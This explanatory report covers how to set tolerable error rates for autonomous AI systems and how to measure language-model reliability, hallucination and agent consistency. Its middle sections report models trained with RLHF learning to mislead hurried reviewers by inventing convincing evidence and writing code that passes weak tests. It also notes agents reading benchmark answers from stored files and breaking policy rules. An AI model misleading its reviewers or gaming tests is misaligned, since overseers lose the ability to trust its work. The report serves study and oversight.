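Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service, for $4. It covers about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they are sent, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After that, the system works alone unless its rules call for a clinician. Doctors then review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

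Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic has also reported 97% agreement and no adverse events. The sample is small, with 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600.

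To apply a human baseline, Utah would need to know how often two doctors disagree about the same request. If they differ on 9% of renewals, the AI may already be as good as a doctor. The agreement rate is also a poor measure of the AI's error rate, because either party may be wrong when they disagree. The choice between an average and a careful human as the baseline matters here, as it does for driving. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's health record, and compared the AI's information with what clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. A doctor with the full record and time to read it would set a higher bar. The state's medical board wants the pilot halted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*.

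Applying a limit on personal risk also requires knowing what share of wrong renewals are fatal. Suppose all the disputed renewals, 9% of the total, were wrong and 1 in 1,000 wrong renewals were fatal. A patient who renewed four times a year without a doctor's check would face a yearly risk of 4 × 0.09 × 0.001, or about 1 in 2,800, which HSE would class as unacceptable. If only 1 in 100,000 were fatal, the risk would be about 1 in 280,000, well inside the tolerable region. The agreement rate can't be used to determine which of these fatality rates is closer to the truth.

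The cost method is a way to decide when to stop paying doctors to check renewals. If each check costs $10 and checking 100 renewals stops nine wrong ones, checking is worthwhile as long as the average wrong renewal would do more than about $110 of harm. If the AI improved until only 1 renewal in 1,000 was wrong, that threshold would rise to $10,000. Checking could then still make sense for a medicine that is dangerous in the wrong dose, but probably not for a mild one.

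### An administrative case: calculating food benefits

American states work out how much food assistance each household receives, and auditors recheck a sample of cases. The US Department of Agriculture reported in June 2025 that the payment error rate for fiscal year 2024 was 10.93%. This is the share of benefit money that states overpaid or underpaid, and it includes mistakes by households as well as by staff. State rates ran from about 3% in South Dakota to about 25% in Alaska.

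An AI system that got 8% of the money wrong would beat the national average but do far worse than South Dakota's staff. HSE's bands do not apply directly, but a state could similarly limit the chance that any one household wrongly loses its benefits. An average over dollars can hide that risk.

A 2025 federal law gives states a cost-based target. From fiscal year 2028 at the earliest, a state with an error rate of 10% or more must pay 15% of its benefit costs, while a state below 6% pays nothing. A state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year would save $150 million by cutting its error rate from 10.93% to just under 6%. Cutting the rate further, to 0.6%, would correct about $54 million more in wrong payments but save the state nothing under this rule. A state that considered only its own budget would therefore stop just under 6%, regardless of how much the remaining errors cost households.

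### The target for the database agent

The company has no record of how often its administrators destroyed data when they did these jobs themselves, and nobody's life is at stake, so it starts from cost. Ending approvals would save almost 1,700 hours a year, worth about $83,000 at $50 an hour. At $20,000 per loss, about four extra losses a year would cancel the saving. The company's estimate of the cost per loss is rough, so it decides to tolerate two unrecovered losses a year:

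**2 losses ÷ 200,000 risky actions = 10⁻⁵ per action**

The target is one unrecovered loss in 100,000 risky actions. The agent can err more often than that if staff or backups reliably catch or undo some of its errors. If they caught or undid nine in ten, the agent could make one error in 10,000 risky actions and still meet the target.

The target of two losses a year is an average. If losses are independent, an agent exactly on target will still cause three or more in about one year out of three, so a single bad year does not prove that it has missed the target.

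Both inputs could be wrong. Here is the permitted rate per action if either is out by a factor of ten:

| Tolerated losses per year | 20,000 actions | 200,000 actions | 2,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |

A tenfold mistake in either input moves the target by one nine, and two such mistakes can move it by two nines or cancel out. The tolerated loss is a judgement, which the company can test by asking how much a loss would harm its worst-affected customer. The company can count the actions from the agent's logs, but the count will change as managers give the agent more work. If the workload grew to 2 million risky actions a year and the company kept its target at 10⁻⁵, it would be accepting 20 losses a year without having decided to.

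## Measuring how often language models are wrong and whether people notice

The company has decided to tolerate one unrecovered loss in 100,000 risky actions. Whether its agent meets that target depends partly on how often the agent errs and how many of those errors the administrator notices. Researchers have measured both for language models, mostly by asking questions with known answers. Wrong answers are easier to count than wrong deletions, but counting them raises most of the same problems.

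### Errors on easy questions

Between 2020 and 2023, developers made language models much larger and trained them to follow instructions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, examined whether people could depend on the resulting models. They compared 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI (the latest were two versions of GPT-4), ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience research project.

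The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions, and transformed information, for example by putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. The researchers asked every question in 15 different wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They classified each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, a category that included refusals and text that did not answer the question.

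They also ran two studies with people. In one, participants judged how hard the questions were, which gave each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100. In the other, participants read the models' answers and said whether each was correct.

Models made more errors on questions that people considered hard, so a person's sense of difficulty was somewhat useful for predicting errors. But models still made errors on the easiest questions, where no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and it was almost perfect on the easier ones only in science. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail when asked to add 3913 and 92, then succeed when the same sum is written with a plus sign.

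Delegating only easy work to these models would therefore rarely have been safe, even though that is an obvious way to limit a system's operating domain, the set of conditions in which it may act alone.

The larger and better-trained models also avoided answering much less often, and GPT-4 almost never did. Correct answers replaced some of the avoidant ones, but wrong answers replaced many others, and models were hardly more likely to avoid harder questions. Much of the early models' avoidance was irrelevant text rather than an admission of ignorance, so part of this change is less worrying than it sounds. But users can see that irrelevant text is useless, while they have to check a plausible answer to find out that it is wrong.

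People in the second study often accepted wrong answers as correct at almost every level of difficulty, and they did not become more suspicious as the questions got harder. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check and people made few such mistakes. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have done better on questions in their own field.

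### Wrong answers that became more convincing

One common way to train a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook some kinds of error, this training can favour answers that contain them.

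*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no attempt to make the model deceptive. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Reviewers earned more when they judged correctly.

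The researchers trained the reading model on two kinds of feedback. The programming task had too little human feedback, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which was close to how the students checked programs. The table gives the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted as correct.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
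| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers overall after the models were trained, although the models had barely become more accurate. They spent at least as much time on the answers produced after training, so the increase was not due to less effort. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, while the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the students' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the original feedback.

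Such training raises one term in the harm formula, the share of errors that nobody catches. Suppose it also cuts a model's error rate from 10% to 7%, while the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 41% to 65%. The number of missed errors per 100 answers then rises from about 4.1 to about 4.6, so harm increases slightly even though the model makes fewer errors.

These were small models by 2026 standards, and the reviewers had limited time, so the percentages do not apply directly to current models or to the company's administrator. But the administrator has only half a minute for each action, less than any of the reviewers had. A deletion may be easier to check than an argument about a long passage, especially if the screen shows how many customers it will affect. The exception for anagrams in Zhou and colleagues' study suggests that making an action quick to verify could help more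 than telling reviewers to be careful.

### Why tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models answer when they should decline. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Some are to be expected after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, because many facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

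Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model that doesn't know a birthday can only score by guessing, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who choose the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

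The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it does not show how much benchmarks influenced any particular model. Other pressures may have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues, for example, point out that developers' training often penalised hedged answers.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

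**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)**

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues later gave the name "open rubric" to tests that state their penalties in this way. Such tests show whether a model becomes more cautious when the stakes rise.

A company can base the penalty on its own costs. Each time the database agent acts without asking, it saves half a minute of the administrator's time, worth about 42 cents. An unrecovered loss costs $20,000, or about 48,000 times as much. If every error led to such a loss, the agent should ask for approval unless it was about 99.998% sure. Checking whether an agent's stated confidence was accurate at that level would take tens of thousands of actions, and agents' confidence in their own success is often inaccurate. Backups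 lower the threshold by reducing the cost of some errors.

### Four measures of the same answers

Suppose a tester asks N questions and gets R right answers, W wrong answers and D cases where the model declines. Reports of reliability use at least four different measures:

- Accuracy is R/N, the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The error rate is W/N, the share of all questions that it gets wrong.
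- The abstention rate is D/N, the share that it declines.
- The error rate among answers given is W/(R + W).

The error rate across all questions is the measure needed to estimate how much harm to expect from a fixed workload. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the error rate among only the questions the model answered. Accuracy can replace these measures only if the model always answers.

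The table compares two pairs of models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives the first pair's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The second pair's results are from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The company publishes the percentage of right answers and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). The other figures for this pair are calculated from those two numbers and the hallucination rate it reports, and the declined answers include partial ones.

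| Model | Test | Accuracy | Error rate | Declined | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | AA-Omniscience | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | AA-Omniscience | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

(Rounding makes the third row add up to 101%.)

In both pairs, the model with higher accuracy also gives more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, o4-mini would rank above gpt-5-thinking-mini by accuracy because it gives two more right answers per 100 questions, but it also gives 49 more wrong ones.

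The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores 1, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −k, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only when k is below about 0.54, meaning that a wrong answer does less than about 54% as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but it is unlikely to be true for a pharmacist. For o4-mini to score higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, k would have to be below about 0.04.

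A model can lower its error rate without being able to tell which questions it would get wrong. If it declines half its questions at random, it halves its errors but also its right answers. If o4-mini had declined at random as often as gpt-5-thinking-mini did, it would have got about 12% of the questions right. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, which suggests that it declined mostly where it would have been wrong. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two models may also differ in what they know. Testers can check directly by making a model answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets wrong.

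Organisations calculate "hallucination rate" using different totals. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, while Artificial Analysis divides them by only the questions the model did not get right, including those it did not answer. By Artificial Analysis's definition, Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has one of about 69%, although it gets only 22% of all questions wrong.

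Even a single company's published error rate can change within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. The same revision lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's in both versions, but a prediction of yearly harm based on Astra's rate would have fallen by about half that day.

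### What has changed by 2026

Models now decline to answer far more selectively than those Zhou and colleagues tested. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. According to Artificial Analysis, the leading score was 33 by spring 2026 and 54 by November. The real improvement was probably larger, because an October revision removed questions that had become too easy, lowering most models' scores.

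The gains have been uneven. In spring 2026 the most accurate model on the test was GPT-5.5, with 57% right, but its net score was only 20, so it got about 37% wrong. Later that year, Gemini 4 Carbon got slightly more right and only about 5% wrong. Developers can evidently train a capable model to decline to answer, even though many benchmarks still reward guessing. However, a buyer can't assume they have done so.

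Language models still get some easy questions wrong, though fewer than before. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant of a question correctly on every try. The best of them on this stricter measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored just over 92% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

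These rates probably overstate how often current models fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, whereas Zhou and colleagues used only text. So a company whose agent reads text can expect far fewer errors on easy tasks than one whose agent reads photographs, but it can't assume there will be none.

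The evidence on whether people notice is harder to update. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning, which are now standard, and Wen and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters (learned numbers). Newer models may explain themselves in ways that help reviewers, or their remaining errors may be harder to spot. The cause Wen and colleagues identified would still apply wherever developers reward a model for convincing a hurried judge. Anyone relying on human review in 2026 should measure how well it works with their particular model and reviewers.

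### Sampling and grading for a particular use

Benchmark designers choose questions that separate good models from better ones, so the questions are rarely typical of anyone's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a report on that model's safety tests, warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests for disallowed content do not represent average use. The same caution applies to tests of factual knowledge. A company that wants to know a model's error rate on its own work has to draw test cases from that work.

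A simple random sample gives the right average but may include too few of the rare cases that matter most. Testers can take extra cases of those kinds and then weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose a state tests an AI system that calculates food benefits, and 5% of households have self-employed members. It checks 500 of those households and 500 others, and finds errors in 20% and 4% of cases respectively. The plain average of the two is 12%, but the weighted rate is

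**0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.8%**

The state should report both the overall error rate of 4.8% and the 20% rate for self-employed households. It can use the first to predict the total number of errors, and the second shows that self-employed households face five times the risk of everyone else.

The test should also use the kinds of wording, documents and tools that will be used in practice. Zhou and colleagues took their 15 wordings from realistic sources but did not know how often people use each one. A company with logs of real requests can avoid that problem by sampling from them. The company should test the whole system, including any search tool and instructions, because a model that answers wrongly from memory may answer correctly when it can look things up.

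A model's success rate should be calculated over all runs, including those that produce no usable result. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of language models as tools for medical assessment, ran twelve models three times each. Several made no errors when they finished the task but failed entirely on at least one run. Those models would have ranked among the best if the failed runs had been left out, and might have if each model had been run only once.

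Quick human review undercounts errors if reviewers find wrong answers convincing. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and graders accept 65% of its errors, they will report an error rate of 3.5%, assuming they never reject a correct answer. Graders therefore need more time than ordinary reviewers and a reliable way to check answers, such as a source document or a test that runs the code. They should also agree in advance on what counts as an error and how serious each kind is.

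Using a second language model as the grader is cheaper, but it may share the first one's mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families agreed on wrong answers as well as right ones on the hardest questions. A grader that would have made the same mistake is likely to mark the answer correct. People should regrade a random sample of the answers that the model grader passed, as well as those it rejected.

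For the database agent, the company can take a random sample of finished jobs and compare the data before and after each one to check whether the changes match what the job required. It should classify every risky action as right, wrong or handed to a person, and record separately whether the administrator approved the wrong ones. The agent's error rate is the share of its proposed actions that were wrong, including any the administrator blocked. If the company counted only the changes that reached the database, it would miss the errors the administrator caught and underestimate how often the agent would be wrong once approvals ended.

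A competent agent may make too few errors for the company to measure how well the administrator spots them. The company can then add known errors to the approval queue, using a copy of the database, and count how many the administrator stops. These errors should resemble mistakes the agent has made, such as a filter that matches a few customers too many, because an administrator who stops every attempt to delete the whole customer table may still approve most of the subtler errors.

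## Testing whether an agent succeeds every time

If the database agent attempts 100 test jobs once each and gets 90 right, it may be that it always gets those 90 right and always fails the other ten. Or it may have a 90% chance of success on every job, in which case a second round would probably produce different failures. Over 10,000 jobs a year, either agent would fail about 1,000 times. But the company could find out what the first agent's failed jobs have in common and give such jobs to an administrator. The second agent could fail on any job, so every job would need review. The company can only tell the two apart by running the same jobs again.

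### Success on every attempt

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. In the benchmark's customer service tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records under a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the correct one.

An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. It is less useful when an agent can't retry after a mistake, such as deleting the wrong customer records.

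If an agent has a 90% chance on every attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

**0.9⁸ = 0.43**

while its pass@8 is almost 100%. To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes. If an agent succeeds in seven of eight runs, for example, 21 of the 28 possible pairs are both successes, so pass^2 for that task is 75%.

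Measured values of pass^k are usually much higher than the average single-attempt success rate raised to the power k. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, which would give a pass^8 of 2% if every task were equally hard. The actual figure was just under 25%, because tasks differ in difficulty and an agent that nearly always succeeds at the easy ones will usually pass them eight times out of eight. Pass^2 is exactly the square of the average success rate plus the variance of the success rates between tasks.

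The same happens when the average success rate is near 90%. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 90% per run on τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, and succeeded in all three runs on 82% of tasks. If all tasks had been equally difficult, it would have succeeded in all three runs on 73% of them.

Two agents with the same average can therefore have very different pass^k values. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran current models eight times on each of its auditing tasks. The last column shows what the single-run average would imply if all tasks were equally hard.

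| Model | Success in one run | Success in all eight | Implied by equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | under 0.01% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | under 0.01% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash look the same after one run, but Gemini can be relied on for about a sixth of the tasks and Kimi for none.

The ranking of two models can also reverse when success on every run is required instead of success on at least one. In the coding tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. A developer who can check several attempts would do better with Opus, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

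Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran the test most like the database company's work, reported in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks. Many failed runs made valid changes to the database and ended normally, so the lack of an error message was poor evidence of success.

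### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent can pass the same test five times and still fail when a user words the request differently. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure four dimensions of reliability, using twelve metrics in all.

Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out the same way. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, the main score for that task is

**(2p − 1)²**

Five identical outcomes score 1, a split of four to one scores 0.36, and a split of three to two scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues also check whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources on each run.

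Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change:

**accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1**

They reworded each task in five ways, injected faults such as timeouts with 20% probability, and changed data formats and the names of tool settings.

Predictability is whether the agent's confidence is a guide to its success. After each task the agent gives a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the outcome y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score is

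**1 − average of (c − y)²**

A failure at 90% confidence scores 0.19, while a failure at 50% scores 0.75. The formula combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that tasks with 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time, and discrimination means that confidence is higher on tasks that succeed than on those that fail.

Safety, in their narrow sense, is how seldom and how mildly the agent breaks rules:

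**1 − probability of a violation × average severity of a violation**

A language model checks the record of each run for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety. An agent that broke a rule catastrophically in 1% of tasks and behaved perfectly in the rest would score 0.99 for safety, and if safety were averaged in, a small gain in consistency would cancel the loss. Rabanser and colleagues treat any fall in safety as a breach of a separate, hard constraint. Even reported separately, a safety score of 0.99 looks reassuring, so a company should also count the severe violations.

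### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but they dropped 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

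Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, shows accuracy ranging from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

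That range is narrow partly because of how the score works. Every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness, which left little room to improve. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate, because it kept failing the same tasks. A model that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time becomes less consistent, though few users would call it worse. The results show that reliability in this sense lags behind accuracy, but they don't show that newer agents have fewer tasks they complete on every attempt.

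The separate dimensions are more informative than the average. Calibration and rule-keeping both improved noticeably. The most accurate agent broke no rules in 99% of tasks, compared with 67% for the least accurate. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Most agents recovered well from technical faults, but some did much worse when a request was reworded.

Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. A company that sent only the agent's low-confidence jobs to an administrator would therefore miss many failures, even if the agent's average confidence was accurate.

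Rabanser and colleagues advise that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. When a person reviews the output first, an inconsistent suggestion is only a nuisance, and they think this is why coding assistants spread despite their errors. Without review, each error takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. If the database company ended approvals, its agent would go from assisting to acting on its own without becoming any more reliable.

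### Objections

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover little of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might have given different results. The language model that judged violations can also make mistakes. With 26 airline tasks, a single task changes the result by almost four percentage points. These limits matter most when choosing between two models with similar scores.

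Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure because two agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, but only near perfect accuracy, and they say agents are still far from that on realistic tasks.

Newer evidence gives the objection some support. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software calls, the leading models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they had to succeed in all five runs instead of one. A small model, gpt-5.4-mini, lost 26.3 points. But on FinancialAuditBench, Claude Opus 5.5 lost 21 points over five runs. More capable models seem to be consistent on tasks well within their abilities, but a company has to run its own tasks repeatedly to find out whether a model can handle them that easily.

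### Random and repeated mistakes

Repeated runs also show whether an agent keeps making the same mistake or makes different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

**error = bias² + variance**

If a model picks the same wrong answer every time, all of its error is bias. Variance is the part of the error that comes from answers changing between attempts. Hägele and colleagues calculate variance as a share of total error, so 0 means the mistakes are always the same and 1 means they are entirely random.

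They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The random share was larger when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Task difficulty might have explained this, because harder tasks take longer, so the researchers split the attempts at each task into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts had a clearly higher random share but about the same accuracy.

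Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the random share of those errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Random error can shrink even when its share rises. For example, if a model's total error halves while the random share goes from 50% to 70%, random error falls by 30%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They extrapolated from models that are now old, and they did not establish why variance grows with length. They expect bias to dominate where developers have trained a model towards the wrong objective, but their tasks did not test this.

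The split matters to a company because the two kinds of error need different remedies. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change. Deletions can't be averaged, but the database agent could draft each one three times before running it, and the company could send the job to the administrator whenever the drafts selected different customers. This would catch many random errors but no error that the agent makes every time.

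### A minimal test

With a fixed budget, a company has to choose between testing more jobs and repeating each job more often. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how both affect the precision of the average success rate:

**variance of the average = (variance between jobs + run-to-run variance ÷ runs per job) ÷ number of jobs**

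Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time and half the variation comes from each source. A thousand runs then give these standard errors, meaning the typical distance between the measured average and the true one:

| Jobs | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.6 points |
| 50 | 20 | 3.1 points |

Running many jobs once each gives the most precise average but no information about consistency. Running 200 jobs five times each is a reasonable compromise. Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra runs cannot correct for a set of jobs that doesn't represent the real work.

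Steps 2 and 3 of the company's test would produce 1,400 runs and about 28,000 risky actions. That is enough to find jobs the agent completes only some of the time, but not to confirm a rate of one loss in 100,000 actions.

1. Draw 200 jobs at random from real work, and define success and severe error in advance.
2. Run each job five times on a fresh copy of the database, with the same model, instructions and tools as in actual use. Keep the correct results out of the agent's reach. Princeton University found that agents could read GAIA's answers in a stored file or look them up online.
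3. Run each job once more with the request reworded, and once with some tool calls failing.
4. Record the agent's confidence after every run, and check whether it was lower on the runs that failed.
5. Compare the final database with the correct one, including rows the job should not have touched. Note which action first went wrong, which also helps in estimating the risk on longer jobs.
6. Report the average success rate, pass^5 and the results under changed conditions. Count severe errors separately, and list every job that succeeded in some runs and failed in others.
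7. Repeat the test whenever the model, instructions or tools change, and compare the results job by job. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired statistical tests for this, because an unchanged average can hide jobs that the agent used to complete and now fails.

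## From errors per step to failures over long tasks

The company's tests measure the error rate for a single risky action, but its customers care about whole jobs. Each job contains 20 such actions, and one bad deletion can ruin it even if the other 19 go well. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. How fast its success rate falls with length depends on whether it can recover from errors and whether one error makes the next more likely.

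### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and an error on one step makes errors on the others neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through two steps is p × p, and the chance of getting through all of them is

**probability of no errors = pⁿ**

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has about a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without an error. At 69 steps, its chance drops just below one half.

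To find the longest task the agent can complete with a chosen probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms. That gives n × ln p = ln s, so

**longest task = ln s ÷ ln p**

With p at 99% and s at 50%, the answer is 0.693 ÷ 0.01005, or just under 69 steps. The table applies both formulas to the database agent, which runs 10,000 jobs a year, each with 20 risky actions.

| Reliability per action | Actions until success falls to 50% | Actions until success falls to 99% | Jobs with no error | Jobs a year with an error |
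|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 | 81.8% | 1,821 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | 98.0% | 198 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | 99.8% | 20 |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 1,005 | 99.98% | 2 |

Each nine added to an agent's success rate per step, as in going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the tasks it can complete half the time about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% adds half a percentage point on a short test, but it doubles the length of those tasks from 69 steps to 138.

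When errors are rare, multiplying the number of steps by the error rate gives nearly the same result as the exact formula. At one error in 10,000 actions, about 1 in 500 jobs of 20 actions fails. The company's target of one unrecovered loss in 100,000 actions is equivalent to about one such job in 5,000.

The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are independent, but an agent's errors often aren't. For example, an agent might write a faulty filter at the start of a job and use it in all 20 actions. At one error in 10,000 actions, the company should still expect 20 errors a year, but they could all fall in one job or be spread across 20. The company should therefore count affected jobs as well as errors, because 20 losses may need only one restoration if they occur in the same job, but 20 if they occur in separate jobs.

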